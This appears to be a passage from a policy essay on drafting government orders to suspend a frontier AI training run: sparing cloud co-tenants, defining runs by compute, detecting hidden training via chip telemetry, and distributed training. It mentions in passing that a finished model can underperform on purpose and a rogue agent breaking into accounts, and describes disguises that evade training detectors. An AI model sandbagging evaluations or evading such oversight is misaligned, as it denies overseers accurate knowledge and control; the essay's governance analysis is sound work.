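Large AI jobs share less hardware, because accelerators usually come in servers of eight, called nodes, and a developer training a large model normally rents whole nodes. The invented developer's 30,000 accelerators at P1 fill 3,750 nodes, which P1 can withdraw without affecting other customers. Smaller customers sometimes share a node or a single accelerator, so P1 should check for sharing before it switches either off.

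All the nodes still depend on shared storage and networks. Suppose P1 keeps the developer's training data on a storage system that 40 co-tenants also use. Switching off that system would soon leave the co-tenants' accelerators (about 14,000, at the site's average of 350 per co-tenant) with no data to work on. P1 can avoid this by revoking only the developer's access.

Internet (IP) addresses, the numbers that direct traffic to machines, are the most widely shared layer. Cloudflare, which delivers other people's websites and shields them from attacks, puts many sites behind one address and tells them apart by the name in each visitor's request. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues find in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that fewer than 0.2 percent of .com, .net and .org domains have a standard (IPv4) address to themselves, while some addresses serve millions of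 domains. Two of the paper's four authors work or have worked for Cloudflare, which has an interest in this result, but anyone can check it against publicly available domain records.

| Layer | How to stop one customer alone | What also stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Suspend that virtual machine | Removing the server |
| Accelerator node | Withdraw the customer's nodes | Closing the hall or the site |
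| Storage | Revoke the customer's access | Switching off the system or taking the disks |
| Network | Close the customer's connections | Disconnecting a shared switch |
| Internet address | Have the host stop serving that site | Blocking the address |

The provider can do everything in the middle column from its own control system, but officials acting without the provider are mostly limited to the options in the right-hand column.

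### Servers and files

In April 2009 the FBI was investigating a suspected fraud of more than $6 million against the phone companies AT&T and Verizon. Its warrant for a Dallas data centre named the target only as "Cabinet 24.02.900" (Lemos 2009, *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*). Agents appear to have taken every server in the space that Core IP Networks operated there, which housed equipment for about 50 businesses (Miller 2009, *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*). Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said some of these businesses were phone companies whose customers lost access to the emergency number 911. Three weeks earlier the FBI had raided another Dallas company, Crydon, whose owner told Data Center Knowledge that he housed equipment for more than 300 customers.

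An FBI spokesman quoted by Zetter (2009) defended the raids by noting that a judge has to sign a federal search warrant. A grand jury later indicted Simpson, so the agents may have had good reason not to rely on Core IP to hand over one customer's machines, but that doesn't show they needed all 50 customers' machines. One of those customers, Liquid Motors, managed inventories for car dealers and was not a target. It asked a federal court to order the return of its servers, and the judge refused within days, according to Zetter's *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (2009).

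In a similar case, the FBI seized servers at 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011 from a Virginia data centre used by the Swiss web host DigitalOne (time from Kopytoff (2011), *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*). DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents wanted one client's servers but also took tens of unrelated ones. He said at least 120 companies were still offline 35 hours later (Los Angeles Times (2011), *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*). Many of these companies were hosts themselves, with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers.

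He later said that the agents had taken a single enclosure of 16 blade servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). Blades are thin servers that slot into a shared case for power and network connections, so removing the case removes every server in it. The bookmarking site Pinboard lost its main database server this way. It stayed up after the first few hours because a second server held a full copy of the data. The FBI returned the machine after roughly one day, but Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011) describes about four days of reduced service.

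Customers can also lose all their files even when the servers stay in place. In January 2012, US prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a file-storage service, in a copyright case. Megaupload had leased 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the government finished examining the servers and then told Carpathia it could delete their contents. Carpathia asked the court to approve a way for customers to retrieve their files first.

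One of those customers was Kyle Goodwin, who reported on high school sports in Ohio and kept his work files on Megaupload. The government agreed that he had a right to his data but would not pay to find and return it. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors estimated copying all the servers would take 22,000 hours. At about 20 hours per server, the job would have been expensive but feasible, since 20 machines copying day and night would finish in 46 days.

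Goodwin first asked the court for help in spring 2012. The judge told the parties to reach an agreement, and after a month without progress the EFF filed a motion on his behalf. The EFF argued that the government had taken "constructive possession" of the data, meaning legal control without carrying it away, and had then abandoned it (TorrentFreak (2012)). Prosecutors replied that users should sue Megaupload or Carpathia as unsecured creditors, people with a claim to money but not to any particular asset (TorrentFreak, *Megaupload Judge To Issue Order On Return Of User Data “Shortly”*). This was a poor answer for Goodwin, who wanted his videos rather than money, especially since the government had frozen Megaupload's business. By January 2013, nearly ten months after his first request, the court still had not ruled on it (EFF, *Brief of Kyle Goodwin in Response to Supplemental Brief* (2013)).

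### Names and addresses

No-IP gives fixed internet names to home servers, cameras and other devices whose addresses keep changing. Criminals used some of these hostnames to control infected computers. On 30 June 2014 Microsoft obtained a US court order that gave it control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft meant to divert 18,472 harmful hostnames and let the other traffic through, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*.

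The harmless traffic did not get through. No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft could not handle the volume, and that only a little over 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active. Some four million hostnames were offline at that point, more than 200 for each one on the list. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) later put the figure at nearly five million. The last users came back online after nearly a week, and the two companies settled (Lemos, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, 2014).

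Russia caused far more disruption in April 2018, when its regulator Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging service Telegram for refusing to give the security services its users' encryption keys. Roskomnadzor began with Telegram's own IP addresses. Telegram moved to Amazon's cloud, so Roskomnadzor blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon addresses, and then more than a million of Google's (Meduza (2018)). The total reached about 18 million. Telegram showed no sign of losing users, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia’s Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018), while dozens of other services had problems.

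Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists failures ranging from cinema tickets to dental scans, but cautions that it could not confirm the cause of each. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, but the outages started after the blocking began, so it is hard to believe that the blocking caused none of them. The way the list grew is more worrying for a suspension order, because an official who follows a moving target from one shared address to the next affects new bystanders each time and may never block it.

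A smaller version of this has been happening in Spain at weekends. In December 2024 a Barcelona court let LaLiga (the top football league) and a Telefónica company require internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. OONI, a nonprofit that tracks internet censorship, measured the effect from January to June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It generally counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network in a given hour failed, while fewer than 1 percent failed from Frankfurt. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

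It found 554,507 affected domains, including those of the Australian Senate and several Amnesty International branches. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. The harm depended heavily on how a company assigns its addresses. Each blocked Cloudflare address carried 226 of the affected domains on average, compared with fewer than three for each blocked Amazon address.

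Cloudflare partly sponsored the study, and LaLiga disputes its methods (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). The sponsorship is a reason to look closely, but OONI publishes its data, and most of the limitations it lists would make its count too low. In November 2026 the blocks hit the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet provider (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*).

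Italy's Piracy Shield system aims to block reported domains and addresses within 30 minutes, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) reports that the authorities had made over 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks by October 2026. One block took Google Drive offline for Italian users for over 12 hours. The blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad* mentions that outage and cites a University of Twente study that found legitimate sites blocked for months. A commissioner at AGCOM, the regulator that runs the system, told Il Sole 24 Ore that its measures are targeted and proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with the Google Drive outage.

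### Why bystanders keep losing

Officials usually act against a whole cabinet or network address because they can find it more easily than the fraudster's files or the pirate's video within it. Sometimes they have no narrower option. A European Union discussion paper that OONI cites accepts that blocking an address may be the only practical measure against a host that refuses to cooperate. But the innocent customers affected at Cloudflare, Core IP and No-IP had not refused to cooperate.

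Courts also tend to hear only one side before the harm happens, in what lawyers call an *ex parte* hearing. No-IP did not know about Microsoft's case, so the judge heard only Microsoft's version, as the EFF points out, and nobody was there to explain how many innocent customers used the 23 domains. In February 2026, a Spanish court ordered two VPN companies to block 16 sites without hearing from the companies first (ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026)).

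Secrecy can be necessary because the invented developer could copy its checkpoint to another country within hours of learning about an order. This is an argument for not warning the developer. The case for warning P1 is stronger, because P1 has much less reason to help the developer evade the order and knows better than the government which equipment its customers share.

Blocked bystanders struggle to find anyone who will fix the problem. When the Spanish website owner Carles Enric complained, LaLiga suggested he contact Cloudflare, and Vodafone told him there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism to prevent 'collateral damage'" (Insider Sport, 2026). Spain's government and judiciary have each declined responsibility (Bustos, 2026, *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos*). By late October, one consultant near Alicante had spent 115 hours without access to his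 own business (Bustos, 2026, *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*).

The courts have done little to protect other customers. In March 2025 the Barcelona court refused to cancel the order because the objectors had not proved, identified or quantified any damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. OONI's figures now provide some of the missing evidence. But on 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal by the security association RootedCON, so it did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. In Italy, the Lazio administrative court upheld a €14.2 million fine against Cloudflare for not carrying out blocking orders. Cloudflare had argued that AGCOM issued the original order without a prior hearing and did not weigh the other interests at stake, according to Punto Informatico's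 *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare plans to appeal.

A drafter should assume from this that judges may not protect co-tenants unless the order itself does.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe particularly the place to search and the things to seize, a requirement lawyers call particularity. For an apartment building, this normally means naming the apartment. Particularity is necessary but easy to satisfy on paper. The Core IP warrant gave an exact cabinet number. Microsoft had a list of 18,472 hostnames, yet the court gave it control of all 23 domains to act on them. An order has to limit the method as well as the target, for example by saying "withdraw the developer's nodes" rather than just "stop the developer's run".

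Imaging a server, which means copying its data and leaving the machine in place, would have spared Pinboard most of its trouble. But a suspension is meant to stop a training run, and copying evidence doesn't do that. If P1 let its half of the run continue for 20 hours while inspectors made copies, those accelerators would do another 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, about 1 percent of the whole run. P1 should pause the job first. The logs and stored files remain on the disks, so the inspectors can copy them afterward.

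Notice works best in two stages, with a confidential warning to the provider before the stop and a public explanation to everyone affected afterwards. A prompt hearing can make up for some of the secrecy. On 2 June 2009 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered data centres and upstream internet providers to stop serving the web host Pricewert, without first hearing from Pricewert. The FTC (2009), the consumer protection agency that brought the case, alleged that Pricewert hosted malicious software and networks of hijacked computers. The judge set a hearing for 15 June, and the court issued its *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) that day.

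Thirteen days may be acceptable for the target, but a co-tenant with 350 accelerators at $2 an hour each would lose $218,400 worth of computing in that time. Bystanders therefore need a much faster procedure.

Exemptions can protect essential services, such as the phone companies at Core IP, but only if someone has identified them. P1 may not know that a hospital depends on software from one of its customers, so customers should be able to register such uses in advance. The exemption should protect the service rather than particular machines, so that P1 can move a hospital's chatbot elsewhere and still withdraw the nodes it was running on. Otherwise, the developer could shield its run by putting such a chatbot on the same nodes.

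The European Union paper proposes another kind of exemption, for addresses known to serve many sites. It also recommends limiting blocks to the live event. Spanish providers have mostly done so, but OONI's results show that this does little to protect other sites unless shared addresses are also exempt.

A deadline for deciding third parties' claims matters more than an elaborate right to make them. US law already let Goodwin ask for the return of his property, and he was still waiting the following year. If officials don't decide a customer's claim within 24 hours, the customer's service should resume automatically. A shell company working for the developer could exploit this, so automatic restoration should apply only to accounts opened at least six months before the order. This limit is unfair to some genuine new customers, who would have to wait for a decision.

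Compensation is the weakest protection in current American law. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to compensate an innocent company whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them as evidence. A statute would therefore have to provide for compensation. Having to pay might make officials hesitate in a real emergency, though a cap would reduce that problem. It would also give them good reason to look for a narrower method.

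### Closing P1's site to stop one customer

An order to close P1's whole site stops 30,000 target accelerators and 70,000 that run work for 200 other customers. At $2 per accelerator-hour, those customers lose about $3.4 million worth of computing a day, not counting losses to any business that depends on it.

An order on day 20 delays the run by only 18 days, because the developer can finish it elsewhere in 37 days. Keeping P1's site closed for all 37 days would cost the co-tenants about $124 million. Withdrawing only the developer's 3,750 nodes would cause the same delay and cost the co-tenants nothing.

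Closing the site makes sense only when P1 cannot tell which machines to stop, for example because a rogue agent has broken into several customers' accounts. Even then, the closure should last only as long as P1 needs to find the affected machines. The protective clause could allow for this:

"P1 must carry out this order by withdrawing the developer's access and the nodes the developer uses. P1 must not switch off, disconnect or remove equipment that any other customer uses unless the Secretary confirms in writing that no narrower step will work and states how many customers will lose service. Any wider stop ends after six hours unless the Secretary renews it and gives reasons. P1 must keep the services in Annex C running, on other machines if necessary. Inspectors must copy evidence and leave shared equipment in place."

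"Within one hour of any interruption, P1 must tell each affected customer the reason and how to object. The Secretary must decide each objection within 24 hours. If the Secretary misses that deadline, P1 must restore the service of any customer who opened their account at least six months before this order. Customers may retrieve their own files throughout. The government must pay other customers for lost service at their contract rate, and pay P1 the reasonable cost of storing and returning their files. This order ends after 14 days unless a court extends it after giving P1 and affected customers a chance to be heard."

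These duties do not delay the stop itself, because P1 can withdraw the nodes before anyone has filed an objection.

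## Naming a training run by its compute

Unlike an order against a building, an order against a training run still applies if the work moves to new machines or a new owner. But it must describe the run in a way that the developer cannot evade by renaming the project. The amount of computing is a good candidate because renaming a large run does not change how much it needs.

### Two ways to calculate the total

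A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If the invented developer trains its trillion-parameter model on 16.7 trillion tokens, the run takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.67×10¹³, or just over 10²⁶ FLOP.

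The formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. If the invented model used 100 billion of its parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take only 10²⁵ FLOP. An order that gives only the total number of parameters therefore does little to specify the size of the run.

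The other method multiplies the number of chips, the time, each chip's top speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose each of the 60,000 accelerators has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a utilisation of 50 percent. Over 39 days (3.37 million seconds), they do a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as before.

An outsider is unlikely to know the utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. For the invented run, that gives a range of 4×10²⁵ to 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. Even with good information, the two methods rarely match exactly. They differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates, and earlier research found differences of up to a factor of two.

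The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU AI Act let developers use either method, with an error of up to 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for deciding who must file paperwork, but a developer that honestly estimated 8×10²⁵ operations could be using 10²⁶. A suspension order should therefore set its limit well below the total that worries the government.

### What the existing thresholds trigger

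The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass this threshold. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and count later fine-tuning toward the total, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes developers publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

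The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, goes further. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not let the department stop a training run. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee in September 2025.

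| Text | Threshold | Main consequence | When the invented run passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification and risk management | Day 4 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publication and incident reports | Day 39 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety protocols | Day 39 |
| S. 2938 (not law) | 10²⁶ | Federal testing before release | Day 39 |

The invented run exceeds 10²⁶ by only 0.2 percent. If the developer trained on 16.6 trillion tokens instead of 16.7 trillion, the run would stay under the three American thresholds, and the model would be almost as capable.

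### Counting operations or dollars

A threshold can also be a price. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a price threshold. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at the average cloud price when training began, according to the California State Assembly's summary. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar double test in New York's original law of December 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature removed the cost tests in March 2026 and instead used the developer's revenue to decide which companies are large.

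Computing gets cheaper, so a training run that meets a price threshold, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million test, may later fall below it. Erben and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.35 times a year, which would reduce the cost of the invented run from $111 million to about $82 million in a year. It is also unclear whether the price should include salaries.

A count of operations suits a suspension order better than a dollar threshold, because two engineers would calculate it in roughly the same way. A fixed dollar threshold has the advantage of covering more computing each year as computing gets cheaper, which keeps a rule aimed at the richest developers. But a suspension order lasts weeks, so its threshold doesn't need to change over time.

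### When a run begins and ends

Developers rarely train a model in one uninterrupted job. They run small experiments, then the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities, then several rounds of refinement. A developer ordered to stop "the training run" could declare pre-training finished and call any further training "post-training".

The Commission's guidelines close this gap by treating everything the same developer does to a model, from the start of its large pre-training run onward, as part of the same model. A suspension order can adopt this rule almost unchanged, but it should add that restarting from one of the run's checkpoints continues the old run. Otherwise, the developer could load the day-20 checkpoint and start counting compute from zero again.

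Some developers may move towards continuous training, with no obvious beginning or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should begin when a developer commits to training that will cross the threshold within a set period. For an order already in force, adding up all the compute that has gone into the current weights is easier.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed attempts

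Pre-training used to account for nearly all the computing in a training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers, one of the stages after pre-training, took about 1 percent as much computing as pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, about 20 percent of the budget went to post-training. The R1 figure is a single old data point, and most of DeepSeek's competitors had published no comparable breakdown, but 20 percent is already too large a share to leave out of an order.

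Much of the new compute goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever worked. The attempts can use far more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that Google DeepMind trained against itself, used about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only changes to the weights would have missed 99.8 percent of that compute. The ratio may differ for language models, but the drafting problem is the same. If an order stops only "updates to the weights", the developer can keep generating attempts during the suspension and train on them afterwards.

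A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Suppose 1 trillion of the invented run's tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 10 trillion generated by a model with 1 trillion parameters. Generating all 10 trillion takes 2×10²⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The Commission would count all of this compute, including the share used for discarded tokens, unless the data is publicly accessible. Counting it raises the run's total to 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP.

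Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because developers can reuse that data for other models, just as they can reuse human-written data. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's rule is better for a suspension, because excluding this compute rewards developers for moving work from training into data production.

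Both sources exclude failed experiments from the total, even when people learned something from them. That is fair for the total, but an order should not let failed or experimental work continue just because the total leaves it out. Rollbacks are harder to classify. If training goes wrong on day 15 and engineers return to the day-10 checkpoint, five days of work (1.3×10²⁵ FLOP) contribute nothing to the final model. The chip formula includes those days unless somebody subtracts them, and the token formula omits them if it counts only the tokens that produced the final weights. An order can avoid a dispute by using the higher figure.

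### The planned total or the total so far

By day 20, the hypothetical run has used 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP. An order against any run that "has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP" would not apply until day 39, when the developer already has its model.

An order that names a run by its planned total compute applies from the first day of training. California's law covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing, and the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large run starts. They can because they have to reserve the machines. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer has a confident estimate a few days to two weeks before training begins, once it has committed the resources.

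However, the developer could respond to the order by cutting its target to 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP and continuing until day 38. To prevent this, a drafter can refer to any plan the developer held at any time since a date before the order, so that the order applies early in a run. The drafter can also add a lower threshold for compute already used, to cover a developer that never wrote its plan down.

Neither test determines what happens to the unfinished model. By day 20, its training has used more compute than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, so the model may be quite capable. Running it is inference, so an order that stops only training would let the developer use it.

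Inference also matters because a model can often do better on a hard problem by generating a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A training threshold doesn't measure the compute this uses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of twenty ways to govern AI while it is in use, rates reasoning-token counts as deployable now but per-use monitoring of power and cost as speculative. An order could therefore limit reasoning tokens on the developer's own service, but the count would not include tokens from copies that other people run on their own machines.

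### What a provider can see

P1 knows how many accelerators the developer rents and for how long, so it can calculate an upper bound on the training run's compute. By day 20, the 30,000 rented accelerators could have performed at most 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 to 60 percent utilisation, they would have performed between 1.0×10²⁵ and 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is 2.6×10²⁵. P1 can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are.

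It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a model. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably do it, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the number format of the calculations is not a reliable clue, because developers train large models in low-precision formats too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperated, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to hide their training.

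Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine routine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on Nvidia chips. The readings reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. On ordinary work, a classifier built from them was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of everything else.

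They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by slowing the chips down, mixing in inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on that one. It recognised at least 90 percent of the training in 15 of the 20 cases, but its accuracy on the hardest workloads was 43 to 87 percent. Disguise has a physical limit because training includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass and uses correspondingly more energy.

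Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That assumption is plausible at P1, where the developer doesn't control the underlying system, but not in the developer's own cluster. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by measuring the chip's power draw with an external probe. The method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. A hardened version caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of four disguises it had not seen before.

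Neither experiment came close to the scale of P1's site. The probe study used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight. It is encouraging that larger jobs were easier to recognise (at least 99.6 percent for those on several chips), but a determined engineer has more places to hide things in a job on 30,000 accelerators.

The errors matter less if P1 considers size first. Suppose 100 of its 200 other customers do no training. Checking all 200 once would produce about three false alarms, and many of the correct alarms would be about small, harmless training jobs. If P1 checks only customers with more than 10,000 accelerators, it may have just one to examine. P1 would then know that this customer is probably training something large, but not which model. Even a correct classifier would still label synthetic data generation as inference. P1's evidence is good enough to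 contradict a developer that denies training at all, but a single alarm is too weak to justify cutting off a customer.

### How well computing stands in for danger

The main argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives come too late. Nobody can test a model's hacking ability before the model exists, and a developer can make a finished model underperform on purpose. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and outsiders can partly check the amount. Compute is also expensive enough that a high threshold leaves small companies alone, and it is somewhat related to ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text.

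A model that predicts better is not necessarily more dangerous, however. In a 2024 critique, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and ability was becoming less predictable, with small models often beating larger ones. Erben and colleagues answer her critique point by point, but some of the evidence in their study supports her. Fine-tuning raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of its original training compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that fits this year's dangerous models may miss next year's.

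They reply that the threshold only has to identify the most advanced 10 to 20 models for closer attention, and that the Commission can designate a smaller model separately if it proves dangerous. This works for the EU because a false alarm there mainly means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer. A suspension stops the work, so the same error is far more serious. The study recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower figure caught too many models, but an order suspending every run above 10²⁶ would still halt harmless runs along with dangerous ones.

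Changing a threshold can also be slow. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year, including whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it can only recommend changes.

Officials should have a reason besides the amount of computing to suspect a particular developer, such as a failed safety test or a report from an employee. They should then use the amount of computing to decide which of the developer's work must stop. Without such a reason, a compute threshold is better suited to deciding whom to inspect.

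### A clause for the invented run

The government believes the run will use about 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the two methods can differ by a factor of two, the order sets its limit at half that amount:

"From 18:00 on 1 March, the developer must stop training any model on which it has used more than 5×10²⁵ FLOP, or for which any plan it has held since 1 January put the total above that amount. The total starts with the large pre-training run and includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of any non-public synthetic data for the model, regardless of when the developer generated the data or whether it kept them. The developer must calculate the total twice, once from parameters and tokens and once from accelerators and time, and use the higher figure. Generating material to train the model counts as training it. Work that starts from one of the model's checkpoints is part of the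 same run, even if it has a different name or is an experiment. The developer may run the unfinished model only to test its safety and may not train on the results. By 20:00 the developer must give the Secretary both calculations and a list of every accelerator the run has used."

Under the clause, the developer can still train smaller models and serve its earlier one. The clause also depends on the developer's cooperation, because on day 20 even P1's upper limit of 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP barely exceeds the threshold. P1's best estimate is about half that, and P2's share is smaller still.

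## Reaching a training run spread across several providers

A limit of 5×10²⁵ FLOP applies to a whole run, but P1 and P2 each see only the machines they rent out. How much this matters depends on whether one developer is behind the run or many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling training distributed when one organisation coordinates machines in distant places, and decentralised when a community supplies the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. The invented run is distributed, so the organisation coordinating it is at least an obvious addressee for an order.

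### One developer, several sites

Large developers usually rent compute from several companies, as Anthropic does from Amazon and SpaceX. A developer can train a model with one provider and serve it from another, so renting from several doesn't prove that any single training run spans them.

A single training run can span several sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites in different regions so that it can train models across them. Companies spread out training mainly because it is easier to find several hundred megawatts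 of electricity in each of ten places than several gigawatts in one.

The three sites in the invented run have three different owners, which makes the engineering more awkward. The main technical obstacle is still moving data between the sites fast enough.

### Why distance slows ordinary training

When a developer trains a model at several sites, each site usually holds a complete copy of it. The software divides every batch of text among the sites, and each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. The sites average their gradients and make the same adjustment before starting the next batch, so one slow link delays every site.

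Suppose the invented developer uses batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for V3. The run then has about 265,000 batches, one every 13 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each gradient is 16 terabits. Sending one over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes, so sending all 265,000 would take 13 years.

To keep the waiting down to 5 percent of the computing time, the sites would need links of about 25 terabits a second, an eighth of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. A rich developer can buy such links. Epoch AI designed a much larger network, with 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre, and put its cost at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. A developer that rents from whichever provider has chips available may have no such fibre, and would then need to send less data.

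### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to do this at Google DeepMind. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far their copies have moved from the common starting point. If θ is the model they started from and θ₁ to θ_M are the M copies after training, the average change is:

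Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the shared parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes forward, because this produces a better model than averaging alone. Every group then resumes training from the new shared model.

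With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the invented run exchanged updates every 500 batches, it would do so once every 106 minutes. Over the same 10-gigabit connection, the total waiting time would fall from 13 years to about ten days.

The saving requires more compute as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to calculate that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. It roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same performance. By the same rule, the invented developer's three groups would need about a quarter more, which a company in a hurry might well accept.

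Later versions removed most of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divided the model into fragments and exchanged them one at a time while training continued. But the groups still had to keep pace with one another, so a failure in one could hold up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026), also from Google, describes a method that lets each group run at its own speed. A central program, the "syncer", collects updates once a minimum number of groups have reported and leaves out any that are late or offline. When a missing group returns, it receives the current fragments and resumes training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

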